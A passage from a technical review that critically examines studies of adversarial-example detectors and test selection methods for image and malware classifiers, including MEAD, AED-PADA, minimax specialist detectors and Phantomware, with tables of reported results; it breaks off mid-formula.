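Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse of mutation-based detection to its similarity to VRO, but their figures for NIN and ResNet-20 suggest that similarity to PCS is the cause. A detector that behaved like VRO should have caught NIN's 184 adversarial examples in the HH corner, since on average 91% of dropout runs changed their label. Mutation-based detection gave only 34 correct answers in total, so it must have missed at least 150 of these examples and wrongly flagged at least 142 of the 176 benign LL images, whose labels changed in fewer than 10%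 of dropout runs on average.

A likely reason is that this method keeps only altered copies of the network that remain accurate. These copies stay close to the original and mostly change the label of images whose top two classes are nearly tied, whereas dropout disturbs the network much more. On these two networks, the method's blind spots are therefore mainly HL and HH, the same as for a PCS check, although its resemblance to VRO would suggest HL and LL.

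The 5.5% is close to the score that any detector tracking PCS must get on images selected to contradict PCS, so it doesn't estimate how well mutation-based detection would do against attackers in general. But at least 337 adversarial examples got past the detector on NIN, and KuK found them without querying it. Neither objection undermines that result, provided the noise did not hide what the images show. The evidence against defences that don't use uncertainty is much weaker. Input transformations lost 4 points and pixel deflection lost 9, on data where most of the images were benign.

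### Choosing which images to label

Engineers who test a classifier on new data often have more images than they can label. Test selection methods pick the images that the classifier most likely got wrong, and many do this by picking those it is least certain about. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) reported a correlation of about 0.4 between uncertainty and misclassification on real data, and about 0.6 once adversarial examples were added. Attacks that stop near a tie between classes would produce such a rise, so the choice of attacks may partly explain why uncertainty seemed to predict errors so well.

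Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set out to break these methods. They used a genetic search modelled on KuK to make two kinds of image:

- Near-ties are images that the classifier labels correctly but barely. On the ten-class datasets, the top probability is at most 0.5 and leads the runner-up by at most 0.01.
- Confident mistakes are images that it labels wrongly with a probability above 0.95.

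Neither definition uses VRO. For CIFAR-100, a mistake counted as "confident" at a probability of only 0.5. The search altered contrast and brightness and added blur and noise, changing each pixel by at most 0.05 on most datasets. On MNIST the limit was 0.5, enough to erase a digit, so those results deserve less trust.

The study covered ten networks on five datasets. Each method could label 10% of the test set, and Hu and colleagues added as many altered images as there were labels to spend. They scored the methods by test relative coverage, the number of errors found divided by the number of errors present or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. The table shows averages over the ten networks:

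| Method | Original data | With near-ties added | With confident mistakes added | Share of confident mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxP (lowest top probability) | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| DeepGini (spread of all probabilities) | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| VR over dropout runs | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| ATS (variety of outputs) | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| PRIMA (altered images and networks) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
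| DSA (distance to training images) | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Random choice | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 86.85%, comes from MaxP's fall from 0.70 to 0.09. This is a relative drop, and the absolute drop is about 61 percentage points. *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, repeats the 86.85% figure.

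This is close to a worst case. MaxP ranks near-ties first almost by definition, so 1,000 of them can use up all 1,000 labels, while 100 could waste at most 100. The coverage a real project would lose depends on how many such images are in its data, and Hu and colleagues note that ordinary test sets contain few of them.

PRIMA and ATS held up best. Hu and colleagues suggest that near-ties often keep their labels when PRIMA alters the image, so PRIMA doesn't flag them as errors. Such images would resemble KuK's benign LL images more than its LH ones.

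### Confident mistakes stay hidden

MaxP and DeepGini found essentially none of the confident mistakes. Their scores on ordinary errors also fell, mostly because of how the scores are calculated. LeNet-5 mislabels 113 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and MaxP found 95% of them, or about 107. After Hu and colleagues added 1,000 confident mistakes, there were more errors than the 1,000 labels available, so the denominator rose from 113 to 1,000. Finding the same 107 errors then gives a score of 0.11, which matches the study's result. This calculation also reproduces MaxP's score on three other networks.

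An engineer using MaxP would get much the same list of ordinary errors as before and would not learn that confident errors exist. Confident errors are arguably the worse problem for safety testing, because nothing about the output looks wrong.

The average fall of 39.80% that Hu and colleagues report for this experiment is doubtful because it relies on original scores of 0.93 and 0.76 for two further methods, MCP and TestRank, which scored 0.47 and 0.25 earlier in the same paper. Averaging the individual results over all methods and networks gives a fall from 0.52 to 0.37, or about 29%.

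Surprisingly, DSA fell to the level of random choice on both kinds of data, even though it compares an image's internal features with those of training images instead of ranking by output probabilities. Hu and colleagues recommend combining output probabilities with features of the input. That may be good advice, but DSA's result shows that using features is not enough by itself.

They also retrained each network on the selected images. With near-ties in the data, 55 of 80 retrained networks became less accurate, and average accuracy fell by 0.33 percentage points. Average accuracy rose by 1.49 points with confident mistakes and by 2.69 points on the original data.

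Some of this difference also comes from how accuracy was measured, because half of the altered images were in the test set. Before retraining, the network labelled every near-tie correctly and every confident mistake wrongly, so accuracy could only fall on near-ties and rise on confident mistakes. A tiny shift of the boundary is enough to make the network mislabel a near-tie. If 1,000 of 11,000 test images are near-ties and retraining makes the network mislabel a fifth of them, accuracy drops by 1.8 points with no other change. Even retraining on randomly chosen images reduced accuracy by 0.97 points on average when near-ties were present, which fits this explanation. Measuring accuracy on the original images alone would show whether the networks had really got worse.

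### Ordinary attacks can cause the same failure

Uncertainty can fail even on inputs that were not found by a genetic search. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked whole test sets in which half the images were natural and half were attacked with FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool. Their score, the average percentage of fault detection, is higher when misclassified inputs come earlier in the ranking. A random order gives 50%. If the model misclassifies a share $m$ of the inputs, a perfect order gives $1 - m/2$, or 75% when half are misclassified.

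On natural images, MaxP scored 84% on Fashion-MNIST, 77% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on SVHN. When half the images in each set were attacked, it scored 52%, 50% and 50%, no better than chance. This is probably because the attacks affect its ranking in opposite ways. Minimum-distance attacks leave the top classes nearly tied, so MaxP ranks those images early, while BIM and PGD can leave confident mistakes, which it ranks last.

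Li, Chen and colleagues built a method that adds a second signal, which measures how thinly the training images of the predicted class cover the region around the input's internal features. This raised the scores on all three datasets, to 67%, 56% and 66%, though the gain on CIFAR-10 was small. On SVHN, a simple count of strongly activated neurons scored higher, at 69%, but it was among the weaker methods on most other data.

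MaxP did much better on attacked text, scoring 76% and 83% on two datasets. The text attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, normally stop once the label changes, so one would expect near-ties. MaxP also scored 84% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but that result is less reassuring because the network must still have classified about half or more of the attacked images correctly. The best method there reached 85%, which would be impossible if more than 30% of the inputs were errors, and some of those errors were the network's ordinary mistakes.

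Uncertainty can still be very useful when only a few images can be labelled. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, selected between 50 and 200 images from a set of 10,000 MNIST images, half of them attacked. The network misclassified about half of the set. Of an average of 125 selected images, 118 were errors when chosen by DeepGini, which is based on uncertainty, and 61 when chosen at random. A method that selects so few images needs only some of the errors to be uncertain, so it can do well even if thousands of confident errors rank lower.

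DSA did even better in that test, with 125 errors out of 125, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues place it in the top group for finding errors in 21 of 22 classification settings. It performed very poorly in the study by Hu and colleagues, which used different altered inputs and labelling budgets. A method that finds more errors may still find fewer kinds of error. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues grouped the MNIST errors by similarity, DSA's fell into about 7 clusters on average and DeepGini's into 16 or 17.

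## Testing a detector against several attacks at once

A detector that does well against one attack can fail against another that stops at a different distance past the decision boundary. Granese and colleagues designed MEAD to expose such failures by attacking each test image in several ways. The detector succeeds on an image only if it catches every attack that fooled the classifier. Most of the detectors they tested scored much lower under this rule, partly because it is stricter than testing one attack at a time. MEAD leaves out attacks aimed at both the detector and the classifier, and these can do far more damage.

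### One miss counts as a failure

MEAD groups together attacks that use the same distance measure and budget. For each clean image and each group, it takes three steps:

1. Run every attack in the group on the image.
2. Discard the altered images that the classifier still labels correctly.
3. Count a detection if the detector flags all the others, and a miss if even one gets through.

Suppose that four attacks fool the classifier on every image, and that the detector catches each attack 90% of the time. If its misses fall on the same images for every attack, its MEAD score is 90%. If the misses are independent, the score is $0.9^4$, or 66%, and if no two misses fall on the same image, it is 60%. The score therefore depends on how much the misses overlap as well as how common they are. It also depends on the number of attacks. With 12 attacks and independent misses, the same detector would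 score only 28%.

The rule also changes what an AUROC means. A detector catches every attack on an image only if its lowest score for them passes the threshold. The AUROC under MEAD is therefore the chance that the lowest-scoring successful attack on a random image scores higher than a random clean image. Guessing no longer gives 50%. Against four successful attacks, a detector that gave every input an independent random score would have an AUROC of 20%, because the clean image would have the lowest of the five scores one time in five.

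### Four attack objectives

Granese and colleagues ran gradient attacks such as PGD with four different objectives. Let $p_c$ be the probability of class $c$ for the original image, $p'_c$ its probability for the altered image, and $y$ the correct class. The attack maximises one of these quantities:

$$\text{Cross-entropy} = -\log p'_y$$

$$\text{Kullback–Leibler} = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{p'_c}$$

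$$\text{Fisher–Rao} = 2\arccos\left(\sum_c \sqrt{p_c\, p'_c}\right)$$

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - \sqrt{\sum_c (p'_c)^2}$$

Only cross-entropy uses the correct label. The Kullback–Leibler and Fisher–Rao objectives measure how far the prediction has moved from the original one. Gini impurity ignores the original prediction and measures how evenly the new one spreads its probability. (The usual definition has no square root, but the same predictions score highest either way.)

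The table shows the four quantities for an image that starts with a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), where the first class is correct:

| Prediction after the attack | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler | Fisher–Rao | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), unchanged | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0.49, 0.51), near a tie | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| (0.01, 0.99), confidently wrong | 4.61 | 3.82 | 2.30 | 0.01 |

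The first three objectives favour confident mistakes, while Gini favours near-ties between classes. Moving an example further past the decision boundary therefore does not improve the Gini objective.

Granese and colleagues argue that each objective contributes adversarial examples that the others cannot produce. This is convincing for the Gini objective but less so for the other two new ones, Kullback–Leibler and Fisher–Rao. If the classifier starts out almost certain of the correct class, the Kullback–Leibler objective reduces to $-\log p'_y$, which is the cross-entropy, and the Fisher–Rao objective becomes $2\arccos\sqrt{p'_y}$, which rises whenever the cross-entropy does. On such images, MEAD's four objectives therefore amount to roughly two.

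The attacks still differ in how often they work. On CIFAR-10, PGD with an L1 budget of 40 fooled the classifier on 95% of images when its objective was cross-entropy, 70% with Gini, 62% with Kullback–Leibler and 54% with Fisher–Rao. Kullback–Leibler and Fisher–Rao probably did worst because both are at their minimum on the original image, so the gradient near it gives the attack little guidance.

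### An example in two dimensions

To show why the objective matters, Granese and colleagues drew 300 points for each of two classes, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. They trained a small network to tell the classes apart, then ran PGD with either cross-entropy or Gini as the objective, at budgets that cut the network's accuracy on attacked points to 50%. Cross-entropy pushed points into the other class's region, while Gini tended to leave them close to the decision boundary.

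They then trained a simple detector on clean points and points from one of the attacks, or from both. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| Attack used to train the detector | Tested on cross-entropy | Tested on Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71 | 62 |
| Gini | 63 | 87 |
| Both | 66.3 | 79.8 |

Each specialised detector did much worse on the attack it wasn't trained on. One fell from 87% to 63%, and the other from 71% to 62%. Training on both attacks gave an uneven compromise. The combined detector was 18 points better against Gini than the one trained only on cross-entropy, but only 3 points better against cross-entropy than the one trained only on Gini.

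All the detector's data came from 180 test points and their attacked versions, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. The attacks also had different budgets, 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini. A budget of 5 is more than enough to move a point from the centre of one class to the centre of the other, although an attack that aims for the boundary doesn't need to use all of it.

MEAD tests a detector on adversarial examples with both low and high PCS, because its Gini objective tends to produce a low PCS and its cross-entropy objective can produce a high one. None of its objectives involves dropout runs, so it does not deliberately vary VRO.

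### Results on CIFAR-10

Granese and colleagues tested five detectors on a ResNet-18 classifier. Three learn from attacked images: Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and dropout variance, local intrinsic dimensionality (which uses distances between internal features), and natural scene statistics (which uses regularities in the pixels). Their attacked training images were all PGD examples with an L-infinity budget of about 0.03. The other two, feature squeezing and MagNet (which checks how well an autoencoder can rebuild the image), used only clean images.

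Natural scene statistics had the best average AUROC under MEAD, at 71.8%. Feature squeezing followed with 66.4%, MagNet with 64.6% and local intrinsic dimensionality with 64.0%. Density and dropout variance came last with 53.0%.

The table shows how each detector did against one objective at a time and under MEAD. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over budgets:

| Detector and distance | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler | Fisher–Rao | Gini | MEAD |
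|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout variance, L1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 50.9 |
| Density and dropout variance, L-infinity | 64.8 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 53.7 | 36.8 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, L1 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 88.9 | 50.8 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, L-infinity | 75.7 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 53.8 |
| Natural scene statistics, L1 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 62.9 |
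| Natural scene statistics, L-infinity | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 71.9 |
| Feature squeezing, L1 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| Feature squeezing, L-infinity | 73.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 58.2 | 52.7 |
| MagNet, L1 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| MagNet, L-infinity | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 78.0 |

In the L1 tests, each detector's results for cross-entropy, Kullback–Leibler and Fisher–Rao differ by at most 0.7 points. This fits the argument that these objectives mostly have the same goal. Only Gini exposes different weaknesses.

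Feature squeezing misses Gini examples under every distance measure, possibly because squeezing undoes the attack completely. If it restores a prediction of (0.99, 0.01), a confident mistake of (0.01, 0.99) gets a score of 1.96, while a near-tie of (0.49, 0.51) gets only 1.00. The confident mistake is therefore easier to detect. If squeezing only shifted the logits by a given amount, the probabilities would change most near a tie, and near-ties would be easier to detect.

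For two other detectors, the weak point depends on the distance measure. Both local intrinsic dimensionality and the combination of density and dropout variance detect Gini examples best under L1 and worst under L-infinity. An engineer who tested either detector only under L1 would wrongly conclude that it was strong against near-ties.

A detector can also miss different images under different objectives. At an L1 budget of 40, local intrinsic dimensionality had an AUROC of 84% to 93% against each objective alone, but only 55% under MEAD. MagNet's MEAD score under L1 is hardly lower than its single-objective scores, but only because it does no better than guessing against any of the objectives.

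Granese and colleagues are too harsh in describing the density-and-dropout detector as worse than random in most settings. Its MEAD scores are often below 50%, but independent guessing would score much lower under this rule, and the detector scored above 50% against most single objectives on CIFAR-10.

### How the list of attacks affects the score

Adding attacks usually lowers a MEAD score but can raise it. Under L1, feature squeezing scores 73.5% against Gini alone and 75.4% against all four objectives. This happens because MEAD discards attacks that fail to fool the classifier. Suppose cross-entropy fools the classifier on 95 of 100 images, and the detector catches it every time. Gini fools the classifier on 70 of those 95 images, and the detector catches 50. The detector scores 71% (50 of 70) against Gini alone and 79% (75 of 95) against both.

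A single attack in the group can also determine a detector's score. MagNet has an AUROC of 97% at an L-infinity budget of 0.25 and 98% at 0.5, but only 53% at 0.3125. The groups at 0.25 and 0.5 include FGSM, BIM and PGD, while the group at 0.3125 adds Carlini–Wagner. MagNet's high scores also depend on budgets large enough to ruin an image. At a budget of about 0.03, its AUROC is 59%.

Even the ranking of detectors depends on which attacks are tested. The averages for CIFAR-10 give equal weight to four groups of attacks: L1, L2, L-infinity, and a group with only one attack, which rotates and shifts the image. Natural scene statistics detects that attack with an AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 62.7% for feature squeezing. Without that group, feature squeezing would have the higher average, at about 68% compared with 66% for natural scene statistics.

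Comparisons between distance measures are uneven because the L1 groups contain one attack with four objectives, while the L-infinity groups contain 12 or 13 attacks. Granese and colleagues acknowledge that a detector is more likely to miss at least one attack in a larger group, so the lower scores under L-infinity do not show that those attacks are individually harder to detect.

Counting one miss as a failure makes sense if the attacker can keep trying without penalty. If the defender blocks anyone whose first input sets off the detector, the result for the worst single attack is more relevant.

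Other researchers have found equally large differences between attacks without combining them. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors designed to spot inputs unlike the training data. The table gives the AUROC for three of them, in per cent, on ResNet classifiers:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
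|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the top class | 43.6 | 86.9 | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 69.2 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.5 | 79.6 | 99.95 | 49.2 |

On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance is almost perfect against PGD and no better than guessing against DeepFool. The probability of the top class does better against DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack, and ranks nearly every PGD example as more normal than clean images. (The study's figures for a 200-class version of ImageNet and for a transformer match to the last digit, which is probably a copying error, but the figures above come from other tests.)

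### Attackers who take the detector into account

MEAD does not include attacks designed to evade the detector, which Granese and colleagues left to future work. Lorenz and colleagues put such attacks last in a four-level testing plan, and recommend testing every detector at least against strong attacks on the classifier, the first level. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that stopping at the first level can be very misleading.

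Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked each detector through its own score, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Detector | AUROC | Successful attacks it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the top class | 2.7 | 99.4 |
| Energy (a score computed from all the logits) | 1.9 | 99.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.6 | 100 |
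| Their verifier | 79.1 | 57.2 |

The verifier is a second network trained on attacks aimed at itself. In a test without that training, its AUROC was about 1%, so nearly all of its advantage came from the training. The training did not always help against other kinds of perturbation. When tested on an L2 attack it had not been trained on, the verifier accepted 96% of the successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

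Vashagh and Razavi-Far also guided the verifier's training with patterns of internal activity typical of each class. This improved its accuracy on clean images but lowered its detection AUROC, which was 83.2% without the guidance.

In another paper, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector for models like CLIP. The detector examines how strongly an image matches a fixed list of general phrases. They report an AUROC of about 98% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 when they trained and tested it on the same attack. After training on PGD alone, it scored 90% to 98% against other attacks. When the attack took the detector into account, it scored 77% to 82%.

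Even the last range may be too high. In the same test, Mahalanobis distance scored 64% to 74%, but only 0.6% in *Learning to Verify*. The two tests used different classifiers and perhaps different forms of the distance, but such a large gap suggests that the attack on the CLIP detector was much weaker.

Attacks can also weaken a batch test's best signal, which for USAD is the spread of features. Zhou and colleagues found that an attack aimed at this statistic cut its detection rate from 100% to 19% on batches of 10. Under the same attack, the rate was still only 61% on batches of 50. An attack aimed at USAD's other statistic, sensitivity to noise, reduced its detection rate less, from 49% to 39% on batches of 10. A defender who dropped the noise statistic because it added little against ordinary attacks would therefore lose much of the protection against attackers who know the detector.

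The layer-inconsistency detector from *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar contrast on single images. It looks for unusually large changes between consecutive layers of the network. Its AUROC against five standard attacks on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96% to 99.99%.

Yun and colleagues tested attacks that take the detector into account. They report the share of correctly classified images on which the attack fails, either because it does not fool the classifier or because the detector catches it. With an attack budget of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, this share was 33.7% in one test and 20.7% to 23.4% in a stronger one. It rose to about 93% when they paired the detector with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Because the share includes every image on which the classifier keeps the correct label, the 93% does not show how much the detector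 contributed.

The range of 20.7% to 23.4% comes from three versions of the attack, which give different weights to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Yun and colleagues report a separate result for each version. Under MEAD's rule, an attacker who tried all three would need only one to succeed, so the protected share could be no higher than 20.7% and would probably be lower.

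## Training detectors on more varied adversarial data

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on images found with KuK but did not train any of them on those images. Their study shows that uncommon inputs can expose a detector's blind spots, but not that training on such inputs would remove them. Other researchers have trained detectors on a wider mix of attacks. This often helps against attacks absent from the training, though part of the reported gain comes from other features of the detectors' designs. The benefit can disappear on a new set of images, and some detectors trained on only one attack also detect many others.

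### Choosing attacks that differ

A detector that learns from ten similar attacks may gain little over one that learns from a single attack. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, therefore look for a few attacks whose examples differ as much as possible. They start from ten: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and five newer ones. The selection has three steps:

1. Train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, to place examples of the same attack close together and examples of different attacks far apart. It ignores what the images show.
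2. Measure how much the features of each pair of attacks differ, and group similar attacks. A standard score for how well separated the groups are sets their number.
3. Take one attack from each group, try every such combination, and keep the one with the highest coverage score.

For $K$ chosen attacks out of $M$, the coverage score is

$$\mathrm{CEFS} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{IDD}(H_i)}{\mathrm{DAD}\left(H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_K,\; H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_M\right)}$$

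Here $H_i$ is the set of features of attack $i$'s examples. IDD is the average distance of these features from their mean, after scaling every feature vector to the same length. DAD measures how much the pooled features of the chosen attacks differ from those of all $M$ attacks. A set of attacks with a total IDD of 1.8 and a DAD of 0.03 scores 60, and lowering the DAD to 0.02 raises the score to 90.

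The score cannot determine how many attacks to use, because choosing all ten makes the discrepancy zero and the score infinite. It measures coverage of the ten known attacks, so it is useful for unseen attacks only if they resemble the known ones.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method found three groups:

- FGSM, PGD, DIM, MI-FGSM and SI-NI-FGSM
- BIM, ILA and YA-ILA
- Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool

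The third group consists of the two minimum-distance attacks, so the encoder seems to have learned to distinguish attacks by where they stop, or by something correlated with that, such as the size of the change. The other two groups are harder to explain because they separate BIM from PGD, which follows nearly the same procedure. On a second network, VGG-16, BIM and PGD share a group. Of the 30 possible combinations for ResNet-18, the combination of DIM, BIM and Carlini–Wagner scored highest.

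The detector examines both the image and a filtered copy that keeps only fine detail, and it has a separate branch for each chosen attack. During training, each branch learns to tell its own attack from clean images. One penalty pushes each branch to produce similar features for its own data and for a mixed set, and another pushes the branches to agree on the mixed set. This is a form of domain adaptation, which transfers what a model has learned from one kind of data to another. The mixed set contains clean images and 500 examples from each of the ten attacks, so AED-PADA learns something from all ten, not just the chosen three.

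### How much the choice of attacks adds

Peng and colleagues tested the detector on seven attacks it had not seen, each limited to two intensity levels out of 255 per pixel. They also trained five older detectors, first on one attack at a time and then on the attacks that AED-PADA had chosen. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen attacks for ResNet-18, in per cent, with the one-attack result first:

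| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 84.4 → 76.7 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 54.0 → 59.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6 → 68.7 | 63.1 → 60.5 | 54.4 → 55.2 |
| Steganalysis (hidden signals in the pixels) | 85.2 → 86.1 | 81.0 → 84.2 | 84.5 → 93.4 |
| Sensitivity inconsistency (response to a shifted boundary) | 76.0 → 76.7 | 70.5 → 71.3 | 53.9 → 56.6 |
| Sentiment analysis (layers treated like words in a text) | 87.9 → 92.7 | 74.8 → 72.4 | 86.2 → 67.9 |
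| AED-PADA | 94.7 | 94.3 | 99.7 |

Including the VGG-16 results, training on the chosen attacks improved the older detectors in only 17 of 30 cases. The steganalysis detector improved in every case, while the sentiment analysis detector lost 18 points on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues suggest that some of the losses came from using less data. On CIFAR-10, the versions trained on the chosen attacks had 15,000 attacked images, while the single-attack versions had 25,000.

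The choice of attacks explains only a small part of AED-PADA's lead. On CIFAR-10, the tested combinations of three attacks from different groups averaged 93.9% accuracy, and those from the same group averaged 92.2%. With VGG-16, the averages were 87.8% and 87.5%. The best same-group combination for ResNet-18 reached 93.5%, which was still higher than every older detector. Most of the advantage must therefore come from the detector's design and the mixed set of ten attacks.

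Training on more attacks did not always improve accuracy. On SVHN, accuracy was 94.3% with three chosen attacks, 91.3% with four and 95.0% with six.

AED-PADA copes well with a change in attack budget. After training on attacks limited to two intensity levels, it was 89.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 attacks limited to one level and 95.2% accurate on those limited to eight. By contrast, the detector that Gong and colleagues built in 2017 detected almost no attacks weaker than those it was trained on.

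But its accuracy on some attacks is well below its average. On SVHN, it was 99.7% accurate on five of the seven attacks but only 74.5% accurate on APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

The test by Peng and colleagues also seems to include attacked images that failed to fool the classifier, since it lists 10,000 attacked images for each attack, made from 10,000 test images. A detector can therefore score well by spotting tampering, whether or not the classifier made a mistake. AED-PADA is also trained to spot tampering without using the classifier's predictions. In principle, it could catch adversarial examples classified with high confidence as easily as those classified with low confidence, but it could also flag many harmless altered images.

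### One detector for each attack objective

Variety can also come from combining several specialised detectors. In MEAD's two-dimensional example, a single detector trained on both near-ties and confident mistakes was a compromise between the two. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) instead trained four small networks, each on PGD examples made with one of MEAD's four attack objectives, and combined their outputs. The networks take only the classifier's logits as input, which determine PCS but contain no information about dropout runs.

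Detectors trained on a single objective generalise poorly to others. The one trained on the Gini objective, which favours near-ties, caught none of the examples in one test that used the Fisher–Rao objective, which favours confident mistakes.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that specialist $k$ gives to the input being adversarial. The combined probability $p$ is the one that stays as close as possible to the specialist it fits worst:

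$$\min_{p}\ \max_{k}\ \mathrm{KL}\left(p_k \,\|\, p\right)$$

The solution is a weighted average of the specialists, with the weights recomputed for each input. Granese and colleagues prove that the best weights maximise the mutual information between the choice of specialist and the verdict. The same quantity measures disagreement among dropout runs, where every run has equal weight.

With only two possible verdicts, the highest and lowest specialists settle the answer by themselves. If $a$ is the lowest probability, $b$ the highest, and $H(a)$ the entropy of $(a, 1-a)$, then making the two divergences equal gives

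$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{H(a) - H(b)}{b - a}$$

The table compares this rule with a plain average:

| Probabilities from the four specialists | Plain average | Minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The rule prevents three specialists that miss an attack from overriding the one that detects it. However, it ignores agreement between specialists, so three fairly strong alarms score lower than a single very strong one. A false alarm from one specialist also has as much influence as a correct alarm.

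Granese and colleagues compared the combination with natural scene statistics, the best detector in their earlier MEAD tests. The AUROCs below are for CIFAR-10, in per cent, under MEAD's rule that one miss counts as a failure:

| Group of attacks | Natural scene statistics | Minimax combination |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 budget 40 | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| DeepFool | 57.0 | 81.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 56.4 | 53.4 |
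| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L-infinity budget 0.0625 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| FGSM, BIM, PGD and Square Attack, L-infinity budget 0.125 | 9.4 | 88.9 |
| Rotation and shift | 88.5 | 82.7 |

The combination did better in 19 of 24 groups. Its largest gain, 79.5 points, came from the group with Square Attack, which changes random patches of the image and needs no gradients. Natural scene statistics scored 9.4% against Square Attack alone and over 99% against every other attack in that group, so this gain mainly reflects that method's weakness against one attack.

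Granese and colleagues then added natural scene statistics as a fifth specialist and tested the combination on the five groups where natural scene statistics had performed better. The combination improved in all five, but its AUROC exceeded that of natural scene statistics in only two. The main comparison also does not show whether four specialists are better than one network trained on all four objectives, because the competing detector used different features and was trained on PGD examples with a different budget.

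### Variety and quantity

Malware detectors often have very little to train on, because a new family may have only a few known samples. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) simulated this with MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. For each of 57 families, Rullo trained MalConv on five samples of that family and about 44,500 samples of other malware. It then missed 60 of 570 newer samples (the 570 included ten from each family).

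A common remedy is to alter real malware until the network accepts it, and then train on the results. Rullo objects that examples made to cross the decision boundary tend to stay near it, and that an attack may not succeed at all on a given sample. Phantomware creates synthetic features instead of working programs:

$$\tilde m = g + \alpha \Delta$$

Here $g$ holds the features of a harmless program. The vector $\Delta$ points from the average harmless program toward the average member of the malware family, with more weight on the features that best separate them. The factor $\alpha$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1. The harmless programs chosen lie either close to the malware family or at the outer edges of the harmless group. This puts synthetic malware deep among harmless programs, where the network would otherwise misclassify malware with high confidence.

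Rullo made 50 synthetic examples for each of the 23 families with missed samples and retrained MalConv's last layer. Detection over all the families rose from 89% to 98%. Using 500 synthetic examples worked about as well, and Rullo concludes that diversity matters more than quantity.

That experiment supports only half of the conclusion. Both sets came from the same recipe, so they differed in size but had much the same variety. The result shows that the extra 450 examples were redundant. Each training step also used a fixed number of synthetic examples with a fixed weight, so a larger pool did not give them more influence.

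A comparison of ordinary attacks on one family, Vflooder, is more informative. MalConv detected only one of its ten test samples before retraining.

| Attack used to make the training examples | Examples | Detected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Header extension | 5 | 10 |
| Changes to unused bytes | 6 | 10 |
| Padding copied from harmless programs | 36 | 10 |
| Section shift | 49 | 4 |
| Three weak attacks pooled, including section shift | 55 | 4 |

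The number of examples clearly did not decide the result. The role of variety is less certain, because Rullo judged it by eye from a two-dimensional map of the features and did not measure it. The five useful examples could have been close to the test samples. The pooled set in the last row contains three kinds of attack but was no better than section shift alone. The test set was also very small, with ten samples from one family.

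Retraining with Phantomware raised the false-alarm rate from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Any detector catches more malware when it flags more programs, so lowering MalConv's threshold might have produced part of the improvement without retraining. Comparing the two versions at the same false-alarm rate would show whether it could.

### Training against the current detector

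A single attack can provide varied examples if its target keeps changing. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier, a second network that checks the classifier's label, using PGD as the only attack. But they generated new examples throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the verifier.

Let $f$ be the classifier, $g$ the verifier, $y$ the correct label and $r$ a wrong target label. For each training image, the attack looks within an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for the altered image $u$ that minimises

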